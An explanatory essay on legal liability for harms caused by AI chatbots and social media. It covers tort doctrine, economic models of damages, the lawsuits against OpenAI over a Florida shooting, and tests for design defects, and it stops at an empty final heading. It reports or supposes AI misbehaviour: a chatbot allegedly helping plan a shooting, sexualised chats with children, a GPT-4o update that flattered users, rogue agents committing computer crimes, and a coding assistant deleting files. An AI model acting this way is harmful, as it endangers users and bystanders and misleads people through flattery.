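# Liability for harms caused by AI and online platforms

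## What liability means and who could be made to pay

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying money to the person harmed. Makers of AI systems and social media face a growing number of lawsuits over how far that duty extends. One lawsuit followed a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for bot helping plan a mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that prosecutors believe ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, advised the accused on the gun, the place and the time of day, and that the widow of one of those killed has sued the company. OpenAI denies wrongdoing and says the chatbot gave factual answers available from public sources online. A federal court in Florida must decide whether she or OpenAI bears the loss.

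### Who bears the harm

Economists call a loss like the widow's a negative externality, meaning a cost that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and that its price doesn't include. She had no part in the dealings between OpenAI and its user, and unless OpenAI has to pay for such losses, the price of a ChatGPT subscription need not reflect the risk to people like her husband. Damages make the company bear that cost, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm.

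Bystanders are the clearest victims of an externality, and shootings are only one way they can be harmed. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the suits in detail. The states warn, among other dangers, that "rogue" AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could commit computer crimes, whose victims would be the owners of the computers.

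Users are in a different position, because they chose the product and could in principle weigh its dangers against its uses. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. People can only weigh dangers they know about, and children are bad at weighing even those. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. If the states can prove this, the users' choice counts for much less, and the harm looks a lot like an externality.

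Some harm spreads so widely that it would make little sense for any one person to sue over it. The eight states also complain of damage to critical thinking, and Florida, which sued in June 2026, calls ChatGPT "a dangerous public nuisance", according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community, such as public health or safety.

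Customers can also suffer financial harm by paying too much after a dominant company shuts out its rivals. The overcharge is the difference between the price they paid and the price competition would have produced. Strictly speaking, this is not an externality, because the loss is part of the price. It belongs to the same subject because a company again profits at someone else's expense, and antitrust law also lets victims claim damages.

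### What a claimant must prove

Most claims for injury rest on tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for damages without having a contract with the wrongdoer. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) explains. The rules therefore vary from state to state. Nine state courts, including one in Florida, are due to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI in parallel.

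Negligence, the most general tort, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must establish duty, breach, cause and damage, and show that the claim is more likely true than not.

Duty is rarely the main obstacle to a negligence claim. Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that modern courts recognise a broad duty not to create unreasonable risks to others. But a defendant generally has no duty to prevent crimes by third parties unless it stood in a special relationship, such as custody, or actively increased the danger. OpenAI made a similar argument in one of the suits over the Florida shooting, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

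Breach means falling short of what a reasonably careful person would have done. The standard is objective. In Choi's account, an unpaid hobbyist who builds AI models must know the same common techniques as a paid expert, and a company cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the whole industry is equally careless. But it does not have to adopt research that few practitioners use yet.

Cause has two parts. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them must be close enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. The second part depends largely on whether the harm was foreseeable, meaning that it was of a kind that a reasonable company in the defendant's place would have expected as a risk. According to Choi, a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how an injury would happen if it should have foreseen the injury's general nature.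 So the harm could still have been foreseeable even if OpenAI did not know of one man's plan. The widow argues that OpenAI knew something like this would happen.

Damage means an actual injury, typically to body or property. Courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, and claims for emotional distress alone often fail. AI widens this gap in liability. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a negligently built AI sales agent that defrauds a consumer, and a chatbot that holds sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe distress. A human who did these things would face liability. Ramakrishnan argues that under existing negligence doctrine no one would be liable for the AI's conduct, because the developer owes no duty of care against those kinds of loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to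 cover AI conduct that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it.

### Strict liability and defective products

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Courts apply it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. A blaster who takes every precaution must still pay if the blast breaks a neighbour's wall.

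Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers legally responsible for injuries caused by defective products. Bystanders as well as buyers can sue under it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability*. Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused her injury, but she need not prove that anyone was careless. One reason courts have given for strict liability is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, better than an injured consumer can.

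The word "defective" does a good deal of work here. Open Casebook uses the example of a driver, Thomas Jenner, who ploughed into a bicycle shop: nobody had reason to think his car had malfunctioned, so the shop's owners had no complaint against its maker. People get hurt by products that work exactly as they should. In 1998 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law many courts follow, sorted defects into three categories, which its page on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* sets out:

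- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own intended design, such as one bottle in a batch with a cracked neck. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A design defect is a danger built into every unit of a product by the way it was designed. Under the Institute's rule, a product has one when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe.
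- A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks.

Nearly all product liability claims over software concern design or warnings, because copies are normally identical. That makes product liability less strict than it sounds, because deciding whether a safer design was "reasonable" is close to deciding whether the maker took reasonable care. Choi observes that most of product liability law has drifted back towards negligence in this way. The requirement to show an alternative design is contested. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reports criticism that the Institute turned what had been one way of proving a defect into something every claimant seems to need.

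Scholars disagree about which of these regimes suits AI. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours product liability because it focuses on defects in the AI product itself. Choi thinks this is too lenient on the engineers and prefers negligence, which examines their conduct. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, expect no single regime to work and would match the regime to the use, so a self-driving car and a chatbot could fall under different ones.

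### What a company may have to pay

Compensatory damages are money meant to make up for the victim's loss. If someone carelessly destroys $3,000 worth of property, they owe $3,000. Compensatory damages can also cover pain and suffering, though these are harder to value. Courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter serious misconduct, but both statutes and the US Constitution can limit them.

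A civil penalty is a sum set by statute, usually per violation, that a company pays to the state. Victims may receive none of it, and the state may not have to prove that anyone was hurt. One version of New York's RAISE Act, a bill on advanced AI models, would have allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

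A court may also order a company to surrender the profits it made from a wrong, which may be more or less than the victims lost. Suppose a feature does $2 of harm to each of a million users and earns the company $5 million in profit. Compensating the users in full would cost the company $2 million and leave it $3 million ahead, while an order to surrender its profits would take all $5 million.

Finally, a court can order a company to do something or to stop. Florida's attorney general has asked for an order that would bar OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order could cost a company of OpenAI's size more than a damages award would.

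### The chain from developer to wrongdoer

Several parties may be involved when an AI model contributes to an injury. The developer is the company that builds the model or product. The deployer is the company or person that puts someone else's AI system to use, such as a hospital that licenses a diagnostic tool. The user is whoever works with the system, such as a doctor at that hospital. There may also be a wrongdoer who uses the system intending to do harm.

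Any of them may be at fault. The developer of the hospital's tool may have tested it badly, and the doctor may have trusted it when she should not have. In the Florida case, OpenAI both built ChatGPT and offered it to the public, while the accused was a user and, if the prosecutors are right, the wrongdoer. Similarly, a social media company builds and runs its service, while other people supply the content. But in the US, Section 230, a 1996 statute, shields online services from being treated as the publisher of what others post.

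An AI system cannot pay damages because it has no legal personality or money. Employers are liable for torts their employees commit on the job, and some scholars argue that developers should be liable for their models in the same way, though Ramakrishnan sees serious conceptual problems with the analogy. Developers are still unlikely to escape liability by blaming the AI system. Choi finds that argument weak because the developer released a volatile system without proper controls, and California has since passed a law that stops defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence.

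### Liability and regulation

Liability applies after harm has occurred, while regulation applies before it. A driver who runs a red light without injuring anyone may get a ticket under traffic regulations but isn't liable for negligence, which requires an injury. For an AI company, regulation might mean mandatory testing or a licence before release. Regulation can also affect liability, because courts can treat breaking a safety statute as automatic proof of carelessness. Obeying one usually helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

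How much weight each should carry depends partly on how liability affects what people learn about risks. In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) discusses medical devices that keep changing after sale. She argues that regulators should rely less on approval beforehand and more on monitoring products in use, and that lawsuits help by producing information about risks. Ramakrishnan fears that the prospect of a lawsuit can instead discourage a company from studying its model's dangers, because the study creates documents that a claimant's lawyer can later use to prove the company knew. Both effects seem real, since lawsuits bring out existing records but a well-advised company may avoid creating new ones. This is one reason Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers before anything goes wrong, which American law so far does little to provide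 for.

### Why software escaped

Strict product liability spread through American law from the 1960s, in the same decades that computers spread. Software mostly fell outside it, for reasons that had little to do with how safe software was.

One reason was the line between products and services. *Software Product Liability* (1990) explains that strict liability could apply to makers of products but not to providers of services. A program written to order for one client looks more like an accountant's work than like a manufactured good. Stanford University's *The Product vs. Service issue* describes how courts had also traditionally required a product to be tangible, which code is not.

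Courts could also classify software as information, which they were reluctant to treat as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the contents of a mushroom guide after readers fell gravely ill, though it suggested in passing that software might be different.

The type of loss probably mattered as much. When a payroll program crashes, the customer loses money but nobody is injured. Under the economic loss doctrine, a buyer who has suffered only financial harm from a defective product must rely on the contract. FindLaw's *Avoiding Tort Claims for Defective Hardware & Software* describes several computer cases in which courts considered whether to limit the customer to contract claims. Software contracts tend to disclaim nearly all liability. Scott (2008) lists both the doctrine and the disclaimers among the obstacles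 to suing over insecure software.

Boggs makes a respectable case for the doctrine, arguing that it lets buyers and sellers divide the risk in advance and that without it the average consumer could not afford critical products. This argument is more persuasive for two companies negotiating a contract than for someone clicking "I agree", and it does not apply to a bystander, who signed no contract.

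According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work*, the shield "has stood strong for decades" but is beginning to weaken. The economic loss doctrine does not bar the lawsuits over chatbots, for example, because they allege deaths. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved the older question of whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Choi adds that AI complicates the question because teams of people manage and update a system behind the scenes while customers are using it. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one, when it asked the court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the shooting, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported.

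## How damages put a price on harm

Economists usually defend liability as a way of correcting prices. An invented example makes it easier to see when damages do this well.

Suppose a company adds a companion character to its chatbot. Each year, the feature earns $42 million after ordinary running costs and causes $80 million of harm to users and others. An automatic filter that cuts off dangerous conversations would cost $30 million a year and prevent $60 million of the harm. Adding human reviewers would cost another $15 million and prevent only $10 million more. If the company pays for none of the harm, it will buy neither safeguard and keep the $42 million.

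### Taxes, bargains and cheap precautions

The English economist Arthur Pigou set out the classic remedy, a tax equal to the harm, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway that pays nothing when sparks from its engines damage the woods beside the track. If the chatbot company owed a dollar of tax for every dollar of harm, the $30 million filter would save it $60 million.

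Damages can give the company the same incentive as a tax, but the money goes to the victims instead of the treasury, and the victims have to come forward and prove their losses. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compares liability with corrective taxes in a survey of research on accidents. He notes that liability also acts as a kind of insurance for victims.

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase argued in reply to Pigou that if everyone affected could bargain at no cost, they would reach the same result whoever was liable. Suppose the chatbot company owes its victims nothing. They could pay for the filter themselves and put up with the remaining $20 million of harm, at a total cost of $50 million. They would lose less by paying the company slightly more than $42 million to drop the feature, and the company would accept. A company liable for all the harm would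 drop the feature too, so the law would affect only who ended up poorer.

Coase did not think bargaining was usually this easy. The people a chatbot will harm next year do not know who they are, and each would rather let the others pay. The bargaining argument is stronger for users, who already have a contract with the company and could in principle pay extra for a safer product. Coase also insisted that preventing harm to one party harms another. Protecting the victims imposes a loss on the company and on users who enjoy the feature, and a court that ignores this loss may do more damage than it prevents.

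In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued that when bargaining is too expensive, courts should put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Parents might prevent the same $60 million of harm by sitting beside their children during every conversation. If their time is worth $200 million, the company's filter is much cheaper, and the company should bear the loss. Sometimes the user is the cheaper avoider. For example, a lawyer can check a chatbot's citations before filing them in court, probably for less than it would cost the developer to eliminate every error.

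### Care, and how much of the activity goes on

Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, gave the standard economic test for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was away. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner should take the precaution if B is less than P times L. If leaving a barge unattended adds a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, the owner should take any precaution that removes the risk for less than $1,000.

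In the chatbot example, the $60 million and $10 million are expected losses, so each already equals P times L. The filter costs $30 million and prevents $60 million of harm, so a company without it is negligent. The reviewers cost $15 million and prevent $10 million, so a company can omit them without being negligent. A court has to assess each precaution separately. Together they cost $45 million and prevent $70 million, which makes the package look worthwhile even though the reviewers cost $5 million more than the harm they prevent.

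A company that leaves out the filter owes the $60 million of harm that the filter would have prevented. It therefore buys the filter, earns $12 million and owes nothing for the $20 million of harm that remains. It has no reason to withdraw the feature, even though the feature causes more harm than it earns the company.

Shavell's model of accidents explains the gap by separating care from the level of activity. Even a careful driver causes some accidents, and she causes more if she drives more miles. Courts in negligence cases ask how carefully someone drove, but rarely whether the trip was worth making. Under strict liability the driver pays for every accident, so she has a reason to drive carefully and to skip trips that aren't worth the risk. The table shows how both rules apply to the chatbot.

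| What the company does | Profit before damages | Harm to others | Profit under negligence | Profit under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the feature with no safeguard | $42m | $80m | −$18m | −$38m |
| Adds the filter | $12m | $20m | $12m | −$8m |
| Adds the filter and the reviewers | −$3m | $10m | −$3m | −$13m |
| Withdraws the feature | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under strict liability every version of the feature loses money, so the company withdraws it.

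The table leaves out what users gain. Suppose they would have paid $20 million more for the companion than the company charges them. With the filter in place, the feature is worth $32 million to the company and its users together and does $20 million of harm. Withdrawing it would therefore lose society $12 million, but under strict liability the company withdraws it because it doesn't receive the users' $20 million. Negligence gives the better result whenever users gain more than $8 million beyond what they pay, because the feature stays on the market with the filter. So the choice between the two rules depends partly on how much of a product's value the company doesn't capture, which is hard to measure and matters a great deal for innovation.

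The simplest version of Shavell's model also assumes that only the injurer can affect the risk. That assumption is fair when someone consults a chatbot and then shoots a stranger. Users, however, can often protect themselves, and full compensation gives them less reason to do so. Courts can respond by reducing or refusing damages when a claimant was careless. But they can't give both sides the right reason to limit the activity, because only the party that bears the remaining harm will take it into account.

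### When most victims never recover

These figures are correct only if every victim recovers damages. In practice, many people never find out what caused their injury, and others have claims too small to interest a lawyer. Suppose that only one victim in four recovers damages. Under negligence, a company without the filter expects to pay $15 million instead of $60 million. That is half the price of the filter, so the company leaves it out. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $20 million without the filter and keeps $22 million, compared with $7 million if it installs the filter.

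The economic remedy is to multiply damages by 1/p, where p is the probability that a victim recovers. Here p is one quarter, so each successful claimant would receive four times her loss. The company would again expect to pay for all the harm, and its incentives would be the same as in the table.

The multiplier has to be roughly right. If a court thought that half of the victims recovered and only doubled the damages, the filter would save the company $30 million in expected damages under either rule, which is exactly what the filter costs. A court can also set the multiplier too high. If every other victim sued after the first big verdict, a strictly liable company with the filter would owe $80 million for $20 million of harm. This error matters less under negligence, because a careful company owes nothing however large the multiplier is.

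American courts do not use punitive damages in this way. They reserve them for serious misconduct, whereas the 1/p argument applies to any harm that tends to go uncompensated, including harm from an honest mistake. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the US Supreme Court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for injuries to people outside the lawsuit, although the multiplier is supposed to account for those injuries.

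### Whether markets and regulators already do the job

A company might have enough reason to be careful even without liability. If the chatbot's users bore all the harm and understood it, they would pay up to $60 million more for a version with the filter. Even if they noticed only three quarters of the danger, they would pay up to $45 million more, enough for the company to buy the filter. Lawsuits would then increase legal bills without making the chatbot safer.

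In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that many widely sold products are in roughly this position. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% after an E. coli outbreak killed one person and made about sixty others ill. Audi's sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. But a later government study blamed the drivers, which suggests that customers punish whatever they believe to be dangerous, whether or not they are right.

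Regulators add to this pressure, and Polinsky and Shavell think liability adds little more. Small-aircraft makers' spending on liability rose about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, but researchers found no fall in fatal accidents that they could link to it. Studies of cars and of a childhood vaccine also found no measurable gain in safety.

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. In one nationwide survey that Polinsky and Shavell cite, victims received 46 cents of every dollar that defendants paid. At that rate, if the chatbot company paid $20 million, victims would get about $9 million. For many of them, insurance would already have covered some of their losses. This argument doesn't depend on juries making mistakes.

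The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky disagreed. In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), they point out that the argument would remove ordinary negligence claims as well as strict liability. A woman whose toaster caught fire would get nothing even if she could prove that the maker had recklessly ignored the risk.

Goldberg and Zipursky also object to the standard of evidence. Few researchers have studied whether liability deters harm, and weak studies that find no clear effect do not show that there is none. Aircraft are an odd test, since a plane needs much of the same engineering to fly as it does to be safe. They cite a 1983 study in which executives of large firms said in interviews that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did. However, the same study found that lawsuits often gave manufacturers no clear idea of what to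 change.

Markets can also react too late. Goldberg and Zipursky say that defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall. Publicity, regulation and lawsuits also reinforce one another. For example, a lawsuit may uncover documents that lead to a newspaper story and then an investigation. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this can happen, but Goldberg and Zipursky consider it much more important. They doubt that markets and regulators would work as well if nobody could sue.

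Goldberg and Zipursky are right that the evidence is too weak to justify abolishing a whole body of law, but it is also too weak to show that liability prevents much harm. They admit that the system is expensive and sometimes unpredictable. Liability's value probably varies a lot between products.

### Free products, children and bystanders

Polinsky and Shavell's argument is weaker for social media and chatbots than for painkillers. They concede that customers react less when harm is rare, hard to trace, concealed or delayed for years. A child's gradual withdrawal from school and friends is much harder to trace to an app than a poisoning is to a bottle of capsules. Parents could judge the danger better than children, but they may know little about a child's private conversations with a chatbot.

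Many of these products are also free. One benefit of liability that Polinsky and Shavell consider is that it raises the price of a dangerous product, which discourages people from buying it. When advertisers pay for a service, users pay no price that liability could raise. The company still loses advertising revenue when users leave, so the market gives it some reason to reduce harm. But leaving a social network is harder than switching from Tylenol to another brand on the same shelf, because users may lose touch with friends who stay.

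The part of the argument about regulation is no stronger. New drugs generally go through four phases of clinical trials, and when Polinsky and Shavell wrote, the part of the US Food and Drug Administration that evaluates drugs had about 3,000 employees. Chatbots and social media face little comparable regulation in the United States.

Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger when the victim is a bystander. A pizza parlour loses customers if its pizzas poison them, but probably not if its delivery drivers hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. A widow suing over a shooting is a bystander like the pedestrian, so OpenAI can make little use of their scepticism against her. Their scepticism is more convincing when the victim is an adult subscriber who can see what went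 wrong. If a coding assistant keeps deleting its users' files, they will notice and switch to another one.

### What people lose without an injury

Researchers have tried to measure the harm social media does to people who have no injury a court would recognize. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments in 2023 with more than 1,000 US college students, including 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users in the main samples. They asked each user how much money they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. A computer would then draw an offer, and if it exceeded the stated price, a student selected for the study would deactivate the account and receive the offer, so misstating the price could only hurt the student.

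On average, users wanted to be paid $55 to deactivate TikTok on their own and $47 to deactivate Instagram. The averages fell to $39 and $37 if the researchers also asked the other participating students at their university to deactivate. To have every participant at their university deactivate, themselves included, the average TikTok user was willing to pay $24 and the average Instagram user $6. About 60% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users were willing to pay something.

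A student who would demand $55 to quit TikTok alone but would pay $24 for everyone to quit is worse off because TikTok exists. She stays because being the only one without it would be even worse. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Students who used a platform they wanted gone most often cited fear of missing out as the reason. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps and found no trap on average, which suggests that students were not just expressing a general dislike of technology companies.

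The numbers do not represent all students, let alone all users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people unwilling to give up their accounts probably valued them more. But 39% of the Instagram users who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

This is an externality in the strict sense, because each person who joins makes life slightly worse for those who stay off. A lawsuit would be a poor remedy, because joining TikTok is not a tort and courts do not award damages for feeling left out. Pigou's tax fits the problem better. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) say that the results strengthen the case for taxing or restricting social media, and especially for regulating design features that make it unpleasant not to be a user. Their earlier paper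 gives the example of Apple's green message bubbles, which show iPhone owners that a friend does not have an iPhone.

Traps also make it harder to measure what users gain. According to *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025), an earlier estimate put Facebook's consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay, at $31 billion a month. The paper also finds that people on lower incomes value Instagram's short videos more than richer people do, so a tax or a withdrawal could harm them most. But Bursztyn and colleagues argue that existing estimates of this kind either hold everyone else's use fixed or assume that non-users lose nothing. In principle, the chatbot companion's users could demand far more than $8 million in total to give it up individually, and still be better off if the company withdrew it for everyone. This seems less likely for a chatbot that people use alone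 than for a social network.

People may also use a product more than they want to. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this in a randomised experiment. Some participants were temporarily paid to use social media less, and their use stayed lower after the payments ended, which suggests that it had been a habit. Others could limit their future screen time, and this substantially reduced their use. People with perfect self-control would have had little reason to set such limits. Allcott and colleagues attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems, based on a model fitted to the results. They also find that people are partly unaware of these problems.

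The experiment took place in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, according to a 2026 summary by Allcott and colleagues. It therefore gives no estimate for children, and an hour that someone regrets is not an injury. But the experiment weakens the assumption behind market discipline that people who keep using a product must think it is worthwhile. A company may earn more from a habit-forming product than from one its users would choose on reflection.

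### When liability works better than regulation

If markets don't do enough, governments can choose between damages and rules. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the better choice depends on four factors, which are who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether it is likely to escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

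Liability works better than regulation when a company knows more than officials do. The chatbot company can work out that the filter is worth buying and the reviewers are not, while a regulator who overrated the reviewers would make it waste $5 million. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) makes this argument about AI. It argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed and changing information they would need, and that large technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. It favors general principles such as tort law over new statutes for each technology. This assumes that companies know the risks of their own systems, which is less certain when a product is new and nobody has studied its effects for long.

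Liability can also be cheaper to run than regulation, because courts deal only with cases in which someone complains of harm, while a regulator has to supervise careful and careless companies alike. This advantage shrinks when harm is common, because much of each dollar spent goes on legal expenses.

The case for regulation is stronger when a company could not pay for the harm it causes or might escape being sued. A company with $10 million would lose little more from an $80 million judgment than from a $10 million one. And if only one victim in four recovers damages, a rule requiring a filter may work better than a lawsuit over its absence. Shavell concludes that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment usually need direct constraints.

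Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator can set a minimum safety standard that binds companies with little to fear from lawsuits. Companies that know their products are unusually dangerous still have a reason to exceed the minimum, because they may have to pay damages. The minimum therefore need not be strict enough for the most dangerous product on the market.

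### The argument from corrective justice

Many people think a company should compensate someone it has wrongfully injured even if the payment deters nobody. Philosophers call this corrective justice, an idea that goes back to Aristotle. It holds that the wrongdoer owes repair to this particular victim because of what happened between them. Goldberg and Zipursky complain that Polinsky and Shavell leave out the basic principle that someone wrongfully injured should be able to hold the manufacturer accountable. Polinsky and Shavell do set fairness aside, as economists commonly do, but they accept that people may value it and that it should count in principle.

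Deterrence and corrective justice can recommend different payments. If OpenAI were at fault for the shooting in Florida, a tax equal to the harm could give it the same incentive as damages, but the widow would receive nothing. Corrective justice requires the money to go to her. It also doesn't justify the 1/p multiplier, which would pay her four times her loss because three other victims never sued.

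Corrective justice fits negligence more easily than strict liability. The chatbot company with the filter has taken every precaution worth taking, so it is not obvious how it has wronged the people who suffer the remaining $20 million of harm. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher argued that people who expose others to much greater risks than they face in return should pay for the resulting injuries, even if the risk was reasonable. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, but a bystander poses no comparable danger to a chatbot company. On this view, a bystander has a stronger claim to strict liability than a user who knew the risks and chose the product. Polinsky and Shavell's economic argument supports the same conclusion.

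## When a design counts as careless or defective

A real jury listens to experts who disagree, reads old emails and decides whether the company should have built its product differently. It doesn't have figures for what a filter costs and how much harm it prevents, as we do in the invented example of the chatbot companion. American courts use several tests to judge a design, and the same feature can pass one and fail another.

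### What an ordinary user expects

The consumer-expectation test is the oldest. Under the American Law Institute's 1965 summary of tort law, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with common knowledge would expect. A car whose brakes fail as it leaves the dealership fails this test, and proving it doesn't require an engineer's testimony.

The Institute gave good whiskey as an example of a product that isn't defective, because everyone knows that it makes people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics. Social media companies could make much the same argument about a recommendation feed, since most adults know how easy it is to lose an hour to one. But fewer know how the feed works. STRIPED (2026), a Harvard programme on preventing eating disorders, describes a loop in which a platform predicts what will hold each user's attention, assembles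 a feed on the spot and adjusts it in response to signals as small as a pause in scrolling. An ordinary user may expect to waste time on a feed but not to become ill, and an eleven-year-old may have no expectations about it.

A company's liability for a chatbot that flatters its user depends largely on how the company advertised it. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his psychiatric medication because he feels better, and it congratulates him. If the company advertised a reliable assistant, he could reasonably have expected a word of caution. If it advertised an adoring companion who is always on his side, the reply is closer to what he expected, though that is an odd reason to rule for the company.

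California's Supreme Court narrowed the consumer expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). A driver had injured her ankles when a wheel of her Camaro broke loose in a collision and crushed the floor under her feet. The court held that juries should rely on consumer expectations only when everyday experience can show that a design was unsafe. Ordinary drivers don't know how a car's frame should behave in such a crash. Few people know how a ranking algorithm should behave either, so claims about feeds and chatbots will usually need expert evidence and a different test.

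### Whether a safer design was worth having

Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about an industrial loader, the California court listed what a jury may consider: how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what it would have made worse. This is close to Learned Hand's formula, except that the jury judges the product instead of the maker's conduct. Under *Barker*, once a claimant shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to justify the design. This helps claimants, especially against a platform that holds all the data on how each version of its feed performed. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 rule, by contrast, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

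It is easier to name an alternative to a feed's design than to show that the alternative is better. A company could show posts in order of time, as Instagram did until 2016, or switch off autoplay for minors. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the apps but saw more material from untrustworthy sources. The experiment studied adults and politics, so it can't settle whether a chronological feed would help an anxious teenager, but it shows the kind of side effect that a jury would have to weigh.

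More modest alternatives are easier to defend. In 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which give minors stricter default settings. According to the Northwestern Journal of Technology and Intellectual Property's *What Teen Accounts Show About Platform Design and Liability*, these features are concrete evidence that a platform can adopt safer designs, though they don't establish liability. But federal courts do not accept a later safety improvement as proof that the old design was defective, partly because doing so might discourage companies from making improvements. They may accept it as proof that the improvement was possible if the company denies that it was.

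For a chatbot, the safer alternative may be an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A claimant could challenge the choice of that training signal as a specific design decision, even though nobody at OpenAI wrote the flattering replies. OpenAI could answer that warmth is useful and that a model trained too hard against flattery becomes tiresome or cold. But it would struggle to argue that a safer version was impossible, because it had just gone back to one.

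### Warnings

A company must also warn users about dangers it knows or should know about, unless they are obvious, such as the sharpness of a knife. A warning does not generally excuse a danger that the company could reasonably have avoided with a different design.

The claimant must show that a warning would have made a difference, which is hard if she complains that she couldn't stop using the product. The parties disputed this in the case of K.G.M., a young Californian who blamed Instagram and YouTube for her depression and anxiety and won at trial in March 2026. Product Law Perspective (2026) reports that the companies argued no warning could have changed her behaviour, because she came for the content and the platform, not the scrolling. Meta also noted that she had never read Instagram's terms of service.

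The judge left the question to the jury. The Los Angeles Superior Court's pretrial order (2025) noted that K.G.M.'s expert meant large, prominent warnings, not a line in the terms. When the user is a young child, a parent is often the person who most needs the warning. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she learned of the dangers only from the television programme *60 Minutes* and would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

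A warning that a feed may keep people scrolling would add little to what they know, and parents would learn much more from being told what the company's own research has found about children. Character.AI, a chatbot service on which people talk to invented characters, displayed a reminder that everything the characters said was made up. The reminder may stop users from believing a character, but it doesn't warn them about growing attached to one. A flattering chatbot may also tell a user that the warning doesn't apply to him if he asks.

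### What the company should have foreseen

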